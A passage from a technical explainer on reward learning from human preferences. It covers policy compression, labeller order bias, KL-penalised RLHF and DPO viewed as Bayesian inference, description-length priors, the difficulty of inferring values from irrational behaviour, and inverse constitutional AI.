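The compressed policy earns as much reward as the policy in the second row but carries less information, because it makes fewer mistakes on common cases and more on rare ones. If $\beta$ is below 0.69, the best policy is to prescribe A to everyone.

### Experiments on people

In *Human decision making balances reward maximization and policy compression*, Lai and Gershman (2024) tested the theory on 200 online participants. In each block, participants saw one of three images at a time and learned from feedback which of three keys earned a reward. Everyone completed three tasks, each with a control condition and a condition designed to encourage compression. The table shows how the compression condition differed from the control, in standard deviations across participants. The last column gives the size of the bias toward the key that was correct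 most often.

| Change from the control | Information about the image | Average reward | Bias toward the common key |
|---|---|---|---|
| One image appeared three times as often as each of the others | No clear change | +0.34 | 0.25 and 0.15 |
| One key was right for all three images | −0.20 | +0.89 | 0.31 and 0.34 |
| One second to respond instead of two | −0.50 | −0.49 | 0.32 |

In the first task, when people pressed a wrong key for one of the two rarer images, they favoured the key that was right for the common image, although both wrong keys paid equally. In the second task, two of the images also had another key that always paid, but people still preferred the shared key. In the third task, time pressure made people press the common key more often for the one image where it was wrong, but did not increase the equivalent mistake on the other images.

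Two learning models without a cost for information, one of which included limited working memory, predicted none of these preferences. However, the preferences were fairly small, and most participants earned less than the best possible reward for the information they used. Some of the bias could also come from participants guessing that a key which worked for one image would work for the next, which would lead them to favour the common key even if they weren't trying to save effort.

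How the cost grows with information is also uncertain. Liu, Gershman and Bari varied the pauses between trials, the number of images and the size of the rewards in four experiments. A cost that grows with the square of the information fitted best, although they chose this analysis after collecting the data. With a quadratic cost, the optimal policy keeps the same form, but $\beta$ falls as the policy uses more information, so each further bit must increase the reward by more to be worthwhile.

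### A labeller who favours the first response

In these experiments, people pressed keys in response to images, so applying the rule to people who compare texts is an inference. The closest animal study is *Policy complexity suppresses dopamine responses*, which fits the rule to mice that turn a wheel to report whether a pattern is on the left or the right.

For a labeller, the situation is the pair of responses, and the two actions are picking the first and picking the second. If the labeller picks the first response a fraction $f$ of the time overall, the rule becomes

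$$P(\text{first}\mid\text{pair})=\sigma\!\Big(\beta\,(r_1-r_2)+\log\frac{f}{1-f}\Big)$$

This is the usual choice rule with one extra constant, which is 0.41 for $f=0.6$. With $\beta=1$ and a reward gap of 0.5, the labeller picks the better response with probability 0.71 if it comes first and 0.52 if it comes second. Bradley-Terry predicts 0.62 in both cases.

A reward model that ignores the order would learn a gap of 0.91 if the better response always came first. If the order is random, the probability of preferring the better response averages 0.618 across the two orders, and the model learns a gap of 0.48, which is almost correct. Developers can also record the order and estimate the constant along with the reward.

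Randomising the order does not help with habits that concern the content. A labeller who picks the longer response 60% of the time out of habit adds the same 0.41 in favour of length, whichever side the longer response is on. From the labels alone, this habit looks the same as a real preference for longer responses, so the reward model would learn to reward length.

The theory doesn't explain why a labeller would keep favouring the first response when the order is random, since a compressed policy would then favour neither side. But a slight imbalance is enough to create the habit. If every pair has a gap of 0.5 and the first response is better in 52.5% of pairs, the optimal policy at $\beta=1$ picks the first response about 60% of the time. A labeller could learn the habit on one badly shuffled project and carry it over to the next.

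### The same formula in RLHF

RLHF maximises the average learned reward minus $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reference policy. For any policy $\pi$ and prompt $x$, this objective equals

$$\tau\log Z(x)-\tau\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi^*(\cdot\mid x)\big),\qquad \pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$ over all possible responses. The first term doesn't depend on the policy, and the divergence in the second is smallest, at zero, when $\pi=\pi^*$. The optimum is therefore the compressed policy with $1/\tau$ in place of $\beta$, the learned reward in place of $Q$, and the reference policy in place of the action frequencies.

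After the last substitution, the penalty discourages answers that are unlikely under the reference policy, rather than answers that depend on the prompt. Action frequencies come from the policy itself and are the same for every prompt, whereas the reference policy is fixed in advance and depends on the prompt. Suppose half of all prompts ask for the capital of France and half for the capital of Italy, and the reference policy answers correctly except for one time in a thousand, when it says "I don't know". A policy that copies it has a KL penalty of zero, although its answers carry about one bit of information about the prompt. A policy that always says "I don't know" gives no information about the prompt, but its KL divergence from the reference policy is 6.9 nats.

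*Many of Your DPOs are Secretly One* (Tutunov, Grosnit and Bou-Ammar, 2025) makes the two penalties equal by replacing the reference policy with a distribution $\zeta(y)$ that doesn't depend on the prompt, and optimising it together with the policy. The best $\zeta$ for a given policy is the policy's response frequencies across all prompts, and the policy's average KL divergence from those frequencies is the mutual information between prompts and responses.

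They then derive a training loss for preference data and show that particular choices of $\zeta$ reproduce eight existing methods. But several of those choices, including the one that gives ordinary direct preference optimisation (DPO), depend on the prompt, so for these methods the penalty is no longer mutual information.

Tutunov and colleagues also prove that optimising $\zeta$ along with the policy reaches a training loss at least as low as any fixed $\zeta$ allows. This is weak evidence of a better policy, because the loss depends on the ratio of $\pi$ to $\zeta$, and training can lower it by making $\zeta$ small on the chosen responses without changing the policy. The paper includes no experiments.

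### A posterior over responses

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) points out that $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, $e^{r/\tau}$ acts as the likelihood, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Training a network toward $\pi^*$ by maximising the KL-penalised reward is then variational inference, a standard way to approximate a posterior with a simpler distribution.

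We can picture the evidence as a test that each response passes with probability $e^{(r-r_{\max})/\tau}$, where $r_{\max}$ is the highest possible reward. With $\tau=1$, a response that scores 2 below the maximum passes 14% of the time. Drawing responses from the reference policy and keeping those that pass gives exact samples from $\pi^*$. Halving $\tau$ is equivalent to requiring each response to pass the test twice. The developer's choice of $\tau$ therefore determines how strongly a score counts as evidence, regardless of how many labels produced it.

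Korbak and colleagues use this to explain why the penalty is necessary. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring text, or on several if they tie. They argue that nobody would want a language model to produce only one text, even if the reward were perfect. They also conclude that the divergence is the important part, because methods that minimise a divergence without reinforcement learning work well, while reinforcement learning without the divergence degenerates.

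They also concede that their account doesn't explain why, in an earlier experiment, average reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence during training. The formula does predict this if the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with variance $v$. The optimum for a given $\tau$ then raises the average reward by $v/\tau$ at a KL divergence of $v/(2\tau^2)$, so the gain is $\sqrt{2v\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}}$. However, a policy partway through training need not be the optimum for any $\tau$.

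This posterior is about which response to give, and it treats the reward as known.

| | Posterior over rewards | KL-penalised optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The reward function | The response |
| Prior | Belief about rewards before any labels | The reference policy |
| Evidence | Labellers' choices | The reward model's scores |
| Effect of ten times as many labels, if the best-fitting scores stay the same | Narrower | None |

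For example, suppose the reference policy writes two responses, A and B, equally often, and $\tau=1$. One developer is certain that A's reward is higher by 0.5. Another thinks A's reward is equally likely to be higher by 2 or lower by 1, so the expected gap is also 0.5. If both train on their expected rewards, both policies will write A 62% of the time.

If the second developer learned which candidate was right, the best policy would write A either 88% or 27% of the time. You can't tell from the 62% that the probability could change this much, because it depends only on the expected gap, the penalty and the reference policy. Training on the average reward is still correct for a developer who cares only about expected reward, because the objective is linear in the reward. The lost information about uncertainty matters when deciding whether to collect more labels or how cautious to be.

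One objection to wanting a posterior over responses is that someone with a fully trustworthy reward could give the best response every time, and if variety is valuable, the reward should include it. A common reply is that reward models are unreliable far from their training data, which is one of the reasons Stiennon and colleagues gave for the KL penalty. But a full treatment of uncertainty about the reward would give more weight to well-tested scores than to untested ones, and the formula uses the same $\tau$ for all of them.

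### Reading a reward off a policy

The formula for $\pi^*$ also works in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives the implicit reward that DPO uses, with the constant for each prompt written out:

$$r(x,y)=\tau\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\tau\log Z(x)$$

Calculating $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible response. But as *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) observes, Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. DPO therefore replaces $\pi^*$ with a trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ and fits it to the comparisons directly, by minimising the average of

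$$-\log\sigma\!\Big(\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\tau\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\Big)$$

This is the ordinary reward-model loss with the implicit reward, $\tau\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, as the score. Suppose $\tau=0.1$ and training doubles the probability of the chosen response and halves that of the rejected one. The implicit reward gap is then 0.14, so the model predicts that labellers pick the chosen response 53% of the time. For it to predict 73%, training would have to raise the ratio of the chosen response's probability to the rejected one's by a factor of about 22,000.

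A DPO policy therefore combines both kinds of inference. Its implicit reward is a point estimate of the reward function, and its probabilities are the posterior over responses that would follow if that estimate were correct.

*Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) shows that turning a reward into a policy discards any constant added to the rewards of all answers to the same prompt. Preference comparisons don't determine this constant. But a reward model also trained on absolute ratings could give every answer to a question a low score, and its optimal policy would lose the information that they are all bad.

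Recovering anything else requires the reference policy and $\tau$. Suppose a trained policy produces A 80% of the time and B 20%. If the reference policy does the same, the two rewards are equal. If the reference policy produces each half the time, A's reward is higher by $1.39\,\tau$. If the reference policy produces A 95% of the time and B 5%, B's reward is higher by $1.56\,\tau$. How often a model produces a response is therefore poor evidence of what its training rewarded.

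DPO also leaves part of the policy undetermined. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that multiplying the probabilities of both responses in a pair by the same number doesn't change the loss. Training could reduce the chosen response from 2% to 0.02% and the rejected one from 0.5% to 0.005%, and the policy would fit the labels just as well. The lost probability would go to responses that nobody has compared, which would then get a higher implicit reward than the one labellers chose. The labels provide equally little information about such responses in ordinary RLHF, but there the reward model at least scores them when the policy generates them.

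### How implicit rewards generalise

An explicit reward model and a DPO policy can start from the same language model and train on the same comparisons with the same form of loss. They then differ only in how they calculate a response's score, but this affects how they judge new responses.

Lin, Seto and colleagues trained explicit and implicit reward models on three preference datasets, starting from three language models with two or seven billion parameters (*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, 2024). On new pairs from the training dataset, the two were about equal, with the explicit model more accurate in 52% of experiments. On pairs from other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate more than 90% of the time. Across five kinds of distribution shift, the implicit model was less accurate by an average of only 3 percentage points and a maximum of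 7.

This small disadvantage mattered when the scores were used to label new training data. Lin, Seto and colleagues started with a Gemma-2B policy trained by DPO, which beat GPT-4's answers 10.1% of the time on a benchmark that adjusts for length. After two more rounds of DPO on newly generated responses, the win rate rose to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model and to 11.1% with labels from the policy's own implicit reward.

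*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) shows that a DPO policy can learn to recognise good responses without learning to write them. This rules out one popular explanation, that the policy has to learn the harder task of writing them. Razin, Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit reward identified the correct route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for the explicit model, but its policy never produced a correct route. Recognition requires only that correct routes become more likely relative to the reference policy, and they can still be extremely unlikely.

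Razin and colleagues' explanation is that implicit rewards depend more on the exact words. An explicit model scores a response from the network's internal representation of it, so a label on one response also affects others with a similar meaning. An implicit reward is a sum of log-probabilities of individual tokens. Suppose the reference policy answers "Yes" 40% of the time, "No" 30%, "Sure" 20% and "Nope" 10%, and labellers prefer "Yes" to "No". If only the output layer is trained, DPO changes the first two probabilities, but "Sure" remains exactly twice as likely as "Nope", so the implicit rewards of "Sure" and "Nope" stay equal however many labels favour "Yes". They prove this for one-token responses.

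With longer responses the effect can reverse. Making one wording more likely lowers the probability of other wordings that would fit in the same place, including those with the same meaning. Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing, then tested them on paraphrases. The explicit models ranked every pair correctly, while the implicit ones were right about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing.

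On real datasets, the differences were smaller and did not always favour explicit models. The table shows average accuracy for six language models with one to eight billion parameters.

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat | New pairs from the same dataset | 75% | 65% |
| General chat | The same responses paraphrased or translated | 67% | 60% |
| General chat | Maths and code | 62% | 72% |
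| Maths | New pairs from the same dataset | 97% | 97% |
| Maths | Maths from another benchmark | 99% | 52% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 51% | 52% |

The implicit reward's ten-point lead on maths and code after training on chat is still unexplained. It means that Lin, Seto and colleagues' finding may not extend to every change of subject, since they tested chat, summaries and instruction following, and left code and reasoning to future work.

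Under the Bayesian interpretation, these experiments show how much the prior depends on the form of the score. Both kinds of model had the same labels and choice rule, so these cannot explain why the models ranked new responses differently. Razin and colleagues calculate how much a single training step on one response's label changes the reward of another response. In a linear model with a Gaussian prior on the weights, this quantity is proportional to the prior covariance between the two rewards. Between a response and its paraphrase, it is usually positive for an explicit model but can be negative for an implicit one. A negative value amounts to assuming that if people like one wording, they will dislike another that means the same.

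## Short descriptions of behaviour and of preference data as priors

A reward model's design and pretraining imply a prior that few developers choose deliberately. One way to choose a prior is to favour hypotheses that take few bits to write down. This approach limits the length of the hypothesis itself, which policy compression does not do.

### Shortest description and posterior mode

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to write it down in a fixed code. The minimum description length principle selects the hypothesis $H$ that minimises

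$$\ell(H)+\ell(D\mid H)$$

where $\ell(H)$ is the length of the hypothesis and $\ell(D\mid H)$ is the length of the data for a reader who already knows the hypothesis. An efficient code spends $-\log_2 p$ bits on an event with probability $p$. A label that the hypothesis predicted with probability 0.5 therefore costs 1 bit, and one that it predicted with probability 0.9 costs 0.15. The second length is the cross-entropy loss, summed over all labels and measured in bits.

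Vitányi and Li, in *Minimum Description Length Induction, Bayesianism, and Kolmogorov Complexity*, derive the principle by taking the negative logarithm of both sides of Bayes' rule:

$$-\log_2 p(H\mid D)=-\log_2 p(D\mid H)-\log_2 p(H)+\log_2 p(D)$$

The last term is the same for every hypothesis. If the prior is $p(H)=2^{-\ell(H)}$, the other two terms are the two description lengths, so the hypothesis with the shortest total description is the posterior mode. Each extra bit in a hypothesis's description halves its prior probability. The prior probabilities sum to at most one if the code is prefix-free, meaning no codeword is the beginning of another.

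Suppose three hypotheses about labellers have the lengths and accuracies below.

| Hypothesis | Its length | Accuracy | Total with 1,000 labels | Total with 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers choose at random | 10 bits | 50% | 1,010 bits | 10,010 bits |
| They prefer longer responses | 100 bits | 70% | 981 bits | 8,913 bits |
| They prefer longer responses, with several exceptions | 300 bits | 80% | 1,022 bits | 7,519 bits |

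With 1,000 labels, the exceptions take more bits to describe than they save, but with 10,000 they save far more than they take. The difference between two totals is also the base-2 logarithm of the posterior odds. With 1,000 labels, the second hypothesis's total is 41 bits shorter than the third's, so the odds in its favour are more than a trillion to one. If the difference were 1 bit, the odds would be only two to one, but the method would still return a single hypothesis.

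Predicting from that single hypothesis can be much worse than averaging over all of them. In *Convergence of Discrete MDL for Sequential Prediction*, Poland and Hutter bound the total squared prediction error over an endless sequence. If the true hypothesis takes 20 bits to describe, the bound is about 14 for the Bayesian average and about a million for a predictor based on the shortest description. They show that the error can reach the larger bound, up to a constant factor, in the worst case.

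A variation on their example shows how this can happen. Suppose 1,000 hypotheses are equally short. Under one, labellers always choose A. Under each of the others, they switch permanently to B at a different comparison, from the first to the 999th. If labellers always choose A, someone who breaks ties badly could wrongly predict an immediate switch 999 times in a row. The Bayesian average gives an immediate switch a probability of 1 in 1,000 at first, and still only 1 in 500 after 500 comparisons.

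Poland and Hutter note that training a regularised neural network and then predicting from it is essentially the single-hypothesis method. Training a reward model with weight decay is an example, using a code in which the description length of each weight grows with its square. The choice of code is therefore a choice of prior. Vitányi and Li try to make this choice less arbitrary by using Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object. This length still depends on the programming language, and no general method can compute it.

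### A guarantee for short hypotheses

Short hypotheses also come with a guarantee that does not require the prior to be right. For a single hypothesis chosen before anyone sees the labels, a standard inequality says that the true error rate exceeds the training error rate by more than $\epsilon$ with probability at most $e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$, where $n$ is the number of independent labels. To cover every hypothesis at once, allow each one a failure probability of $\delta\,2^{-\ell(H)}$. These add up to at most $\delta$. Solving for $\epsilon$ shows that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, every hypothesis satisfies

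$$\text{true error}\;\le\;\text{training error}+\sqrt{\frac{\ell(H)\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

*An Information-Theoretic Approach to Generalization Theory* (2024) gives the bound in this form. For a hypothesis of 500 bits, 10,000 labels and 95% confidence, the square root is

$$\sqrt{\frac{346.6+3.0}{20{,}000}}\approx 0.13$$

A 500-bit rule that gets 5% of its training comparisons wrong therefore gets at most about 18% of new ones wrong.

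*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) points out that the bound holds even if the true hypothesis wasn't drawn from the prior and training didn't use the prior. A poorly chosen prior only makes the bound looser. The bound doesn't assume the Bradley-Terry model either. But it covers only the average error rate, so it doesn't show which comparisons the rule gets wrong.

With 10,000 labels, the square root exceeds 0.5 for any hypothesis longer than about 7,200 bits, or 900 bytes. A model with billions of weights is far longer than that, but Wilson notes that the description can leave out anything the data did not determine. A pretrained network that is fixed before labelling begins therefore adds nothing to the description length. A linear head with 4,096 weights, stored at two bits each, takes 8,192 bits, so with 100,000 labels its true error exceeds its training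 error by at most 0.17.

The guarantee no longer applies if the labels come from active selection. It requires comparisons drawn independently from the distribution on which the developer wants to know the error, but active selection uses earlier labels to choose the next comparisons. Suppose the rule "prefer the longer response" is wrong on 5% of pairs with very different lengths and 45% of the others, and each kind makes up half the pool. A selection method that favours large reward gaps might collect only the first kind. The training error would then be about 5% while the true error was 25%, and more labels would not reduce the difference. Selecting hard pairs usually makes the training error higher than the true error, which is safer but still violates the guarantee's conditions.

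A change in the responses causes a similar problem. If training a policy makes some comparisons up to three times as common as in the labelled data, the error rate can triple, so the guaranteed upper limit on it rises from 18% to about 55%, which is worse than guessing. The increase can be much larger than threefold, because optimisation can make a rare response thousands of times as common.

### Can simplicity separate values from mistakes?

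A reward function can be a compact description of behaviour. Someone who knows that a chess player wants to win can predict many moves without a list of the player's move in each position. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers rewards from behaviour, relies on this. But people make systematic mistakes, so describing their behaviour also requires an account of how they pursue their goals.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, model a person's decision-making as a planner $p$, which takes a reward function $R$ and returns a policy. Any pair $(p, R)$ with $p(R)=\pi$ describes a person with policy $\pi$. Without assumptions about the planner, every reward function is possible, since some planner turns it into the observed behaviour. To compute the probability of the behaviour given a reward function, a Bayesian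 must first choose a prior over planners.

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the natural choice of prior, one that favours short descriptions, fails. For example, suppose someone sets an alarm for seven, presses snooze four times and arrives late for work. All the pairs below predict exactly this behaviour.

| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pursues the reward, but overvalues the next few minutes | Arriving on time |
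| Produces this person's behaviour whatever the reward is | Zero for everything |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever this person does in each situation, 0 for anything else |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever this person does, 0 for anything else |
| Reverses the sign of the reward, then acts like the first planner | Arriving late |

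The first pair is the reasonable one. Armstrong and Mindermann call the next three degenerate, and prove that each is at most a small constant longer than the shortest pair. The proof assumes a programming language in which short programs can apply a planner to a reward and build each degenerate pair from the policy. No pair can then be much shorter than the policy it produces, and the degenerate pairs are not much longer than the policy.

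More observation wouldn't help, because the argument holds even if the AI already knows what the person would do in every situation. Adding running time to the measure of complexity doesn't favour the reasonable pair either. Requiring the planner and the reward to be similar in length would rule out the three degenerate pairs, but a mixture that uses one of them in some situations and another in the rest could still meet that requirement.

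Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the reasonable pair is much longer than the degenerate ones. It has to specify how strong every human bias is and, for example, why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Judgements about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, and even with the order of the questions, so choosing one set takes extra information. Nobody has found a simple way to derive values from behaviour, despite a long search. If the reasonable pair were 100 bits longer, its prior odds against a degenerate pair would be one to $2^{100}$.

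In an online debate about the paper, a critic replied that these arguments show only that the reasonable pair is complex, not that it is more complex than the policy. Every degenerate pair contains a complete description of the policy, and the shortest way to write that description might be to give the reasonable planner and reward. A search for short descriptions would then find the reasonable pair first. The critic claimed only that the paper had not ruled this out.

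The critic also argued that the same reasoning would make simplicity useless in physics, where it works. Physicists explain events by combining laws with initial conditions, and they could construct degenerate combinations in the same way. The critic concluded that something must be wrong with the argument.

A defender of the paper answered that physicists try to predict events, which corresponds to predicting a person's policy. With unlimited data and computing power, the physicists would be finished, but someone who wanted to know the person's values would still have to divide the policy into a planner and a reward. The reasonable pair determines both the policy and how far each action falls short of the ideal. The defender compared the two pairs to compressed files. A file that unpacks into two partly independent pictures must be larger than one that unpacks into only the first.

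The comparison is inconclusive because the two pictures might not be independent. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour computes it from a planner and a reward, the biases can be extracted from that program with very little additional code. But nobody has shown that the shortest program for human behaviour works this way, and another participant said it would be astonishing if people really had a reward in their heads that they tried to maximise.

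Even between pairs of "comparable complexity", a small constant difference in description length can make a large difference in prior probability. If the critic is right and each degenerate pair is built by adding 20 bits to the reasonable one, the reasonable pair is about a million times as probable under the prior as each of them.

The reversed pair is harder to rule out. In most programming languages, "choose the action with the smallest total" is as short as "choose the action with the largest total", so reversing both the planner and the reward may not make the description any longer. Physicists can settle a similar reversal by convention, because calling electrons positive and protons negative would change no prediction. But an AI that maximised the reversed reward would work against everything the person wanted.

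Reward models avoid this problem by assumption. Replacing $\beta$ with $-\beta$ and $r$ with $-r$ in the choice rule $\sigma\big(\beta(r(A)-r(B))\big)$ changes no probability, but developers set $\beta=1$ because they asked labellers to pick the better response and believe the labellers usually tried to. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and hope that a few of them, with enough data, will be sufficient.

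Examining the decision-maker's algorithm might provide some of the missing information. In one example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and have judged from his confident behaviour that he has the better hand. The two algorithms produce the same action but use different information. An observer who could read Alice's algorithm and knew what its internal variables meant could tell which one she was using.

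### Do values pass through a few dimensions?

A 2026 forum post, *Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, argues that human values are learnable only because evolution made motivation depend on a few signals. It supports this with a formula that Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng proved in 2004 for learning from an expert's demonstrations. If the reward is a weighted sum of $k$ known features, it suffices to observe

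$$m\;\ge\;\frac{2k}{\big(\epsilon(1-\gamma)\big)^2}\,\ln\frac{2k}{\delta}$$

demonstrations for the learned policy to come within $\epsilon$ of the expert's total reward with probability $1-\delta$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The post uses $\epsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$, which gives the first two rows of the table.

| Setting | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma=0.9$, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 1.2 million | 210 million |
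| $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=0.1$ | 120 million | 21 billion |
| $\gamma=0.99$, $\epsilon=10$ | 12,000 | 2.1 million |

The post concludes that learning complex values would be hopeless if it took at least 20 billion samples. But the theorem only gives a number of samples that is sufficient, so it doesn't rule out learning values with 1,000 dimensions from far less data.

The post also describes $\epsilon=0.1$ as a tolerance of 10%. In the theorem, $\epsilon$ is an absolute amount of total reward, which can reach $1/(1-\gamma)$, or 100 when $\gamma=0.99$, so the calculation requires accuracy to within 0.1% of that maximum. A tolerance of 10% corresponds to $\epsilon=10$, as in the last row, and reduces every figure by a factor of 10,000. The post does say that its numbers are uncertain, but without them the claim that a bottleneck is necessary has little support.

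Fewer dimensions would still help. Ten weights of 16 bits each take 160 bits, so with 10,000 independent labels the compression bound allows a difference of at most 0.08 between true and training error. For 1,000 such weights, the bound is 0.75, which is too loose to be useful. These figures leave out the bits needed to describe the features. As one commenter objected, a network may represent goodness along a single direction, but that direction has meaning only in combination with everything else the network has learned.

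Another objection is that even if evolution gave the brain simple reward signals, people learn their values from a lifetime of complex experience. A short description of the signals therefore doesn't imply a short description of the values.

The post suggests testing its idea by measuring a model's accuracy at predicting value-related choices as the number of comparisons grows. With about ten dimensions, it predicts that improvement would slow at around 150 comparisons. Noisy labels would also make accuracy level off, so the test would have to separate the two causes. Low dimension would not solve Armstrong and Mindermann's problem, because even a reward with one feature can have either sign.

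### Compressing comparisons into written principles

Description length can also apply directly to preference data. In constitutional AI, a language model judges responses using a list of written principles called a constitution. Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) reverse this process in *Inverse Constitutional AI* by starting from a set of comparisons and looking for at most $n$ principles that enable a language model to reproduce as many of the labels as possible. If every constitution has the same error rate for each label it predicts, maximising agreement with the labels finds the posterior mode under a uniform prior over lists of up to $n$ principles.

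Their algorithm, ICAI, has five steps:

1. A language model sees one comparison at a time and proposes short principles that could explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering method groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm keeps one random principle from each group.
4. A language model applies each principle to every comparison and votes for one response or marks the principle as irrelevant.
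5. The algorithm discards principles that apply to fewer than 10% of comparisons or do more harm than good, ranks the rest by correct minus incorrect votes, and keeps the best few, usually five.

To check the result, a language model with the constitution in its prompt labels comparisons. The table shows how often its labels match the original ones, alongside the same figure for a model asked only to pick the better response. GPT-3.5 Turbo labelled the artificial data and GPT-4o labelled the rest.

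| Comparisons | No constitution | With constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial, with arbitrary tastes such as cats over dogs | 38% | 87% |
| Artificial, preferring truthful, helpful and polite answers | 100% | 92% |
| The same with every label reversed | 0% | 84% |
| AlpacaEval, general human preferences | 73% | 68% |
| AlpacaEval with every label reversed | 27% | 66% |
| PRISM, people from one region who favoured a particular model | 58% | 77% |
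| PRISM, people from another region who disliked a different model | 57% | 61% |

Only the AlpacaEval rows measure accuracy on new comparisons, with 65 in each run. The other rows use the same comparisons that the principles were derived from. Testing and filtering the principles mattered most. Without those steps, agreement with the reversed AlpacaEval labels fell from 66% to 41%.

The method needs few labels. A reward model with 400 million parameters, fine-tuned on the same small set of reversed AlpacaEval labels, reached only 38%. Findeis and colleagues expect that a reward model trained on much more data could do better than a constitution. They also used the principles to look for biases. The principle "Select the response that provides a numbered list format" matched 73% of the AlpacaEval choices it applied to, and 72% of those in PRISM.

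Some of these constitutions are too long by the standard of description length. On the ordinary AlpacaEval labels, an empty constitution did better than five principles, because GPT-4o already shared most of the labellers' preferences. On the reversed labels, reversing GPT-4o's usual judgement, which takes only one bit to specify, gave 72% agreement, compared with 66% for the constitution.

The compression bound gives no useful guarantee here either. Five principles of ten words each take about 500 bits at ten bits per word, and with 65 labels the square root in the bound is 1.6. Findeis and colleagues therefore needed new comparisons to show that their principles generalise.

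They also warn that very different constitutions can reproduce the same labels equally well, so a successful principle need not be one that labellers used. A posterior over constitutions would be broad, but ICAI returns a single constitution. *Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) found that many proposed principles were closely tailored to the comparison they came from. In the third step, it chooses the principle nearest the centre of each group instead of choosing one at random. In *Democratic ICAI*, simulated people with different views debate each comparison, which is meant to collect several competing reasons for a choice.

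### A list of principles is not yet a rule

Suppose a constitution's principles are to prefer accurate, concise and friendly answers. Response A is more accurate, while B is more concise and friendlier. B wins a majority vote across the three principles, but someone who puts accuracy first picks A, and both choices are consistent with the constitution.

Clifford, Amir and colleagues (June 2026) make this criticism of ICAI in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* and measure how much it matters. They used three datasets and six language models. In each case they kept the principles fixed and varied the executor, their term for whatever combines the principles into a decision. A language model with the whole list in its prompt agreed with a majority vote on only 73% of comparisons. On new comparisons, the language model was right 64.5% of the time and the majority vote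 60.7%. Some of the language model's advantage may come from its own preferences, since it is free to ignore or reinterpret the list.

The principles were also ambiguous. When two language models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed about which response it favoured only about 73% of the time, compared with about 80% for the same model asked twice. Similarly, Findeis and colleagues had found that a constitution for the reversed AlpacaEval labels gave 70% agreement when GPT-4o applied it and 59% when Claude 3 Opus did.

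Clifford and colleagues' improved method, ICAI+, discards weak principles early and rewrites borderline ones after showing a language model where they succeed and fail. Agreement between the language model and the majority vote rose to 78%. The majority vote also became nearly as accurate as the language model, at 64.6% compared with 65.5%.

The executor has the same role as the planner in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The constitution and executor predict choices only as a pair, so only the pair has a likelihood. A language model that ignores the constitution corresponds to the planner that ignores the reward, and it was the more accurate option on the ordinary AlpacaEval labels.

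The length of the executor also depends heavily on the code. Clifford and colleagues prove that a decision tree needs at least $2^{(d-1)/2}$ leaves to compute a majority vote over $d$ principles exactly, while a fixed order of priority needs only $2d+1$. With 31 principles, the majority vote needs at least 32,768 leaves and the fixed order needs 63. A prior that favours small trees would therefore strongly favour the fixed order, although a majority vote takes one line in most programming languages.

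### Using principles to choose comparisons

A developer could keep several constitutions and executors that fit the existing labels, and ask for labels on the pairs where their predictions differ. The comparison between the accurate response and the concise, friendly one would be a good choice. If majority voting and putting accuracy first are equally likely, and labellers depart from their rule 10% of the time, the label gives 0.53 bits of information about which rule they use. A comparison in which one response is more accurate, more concise and friendlier would give no information about the rule.

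Some existing systems do something similar. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) describes options by features in ordinary language and keeps a posterior over how much a user cares about each feature. It uses that posterior to choose the next pair of options to compare, and a language model turns the pair into a readable question with examples. *APRICOT* (2024) keeps probabilities for several candidate descriptions of what a user wants. A language model proposes questions and simulates a user who fits each description, so the system can pick the question with the highest expected information gain. *BED-LLM* (2025) applies the same approach more generally to the questions a language model asks.

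None of these systems starts from principles extracted from a set of comparisons, and there seems to be no published test of using ICAI principles to select labels. The closest work is by Clifford and colleagues, who suggest flagging comparisons whose reconstructed label changes with the executor or the language model, so that people can inspect them or revise the principles. They do not test whether labelling these comparisons saves effort. Some of the disagreement comes from vague wording, and another label might not resolve it.

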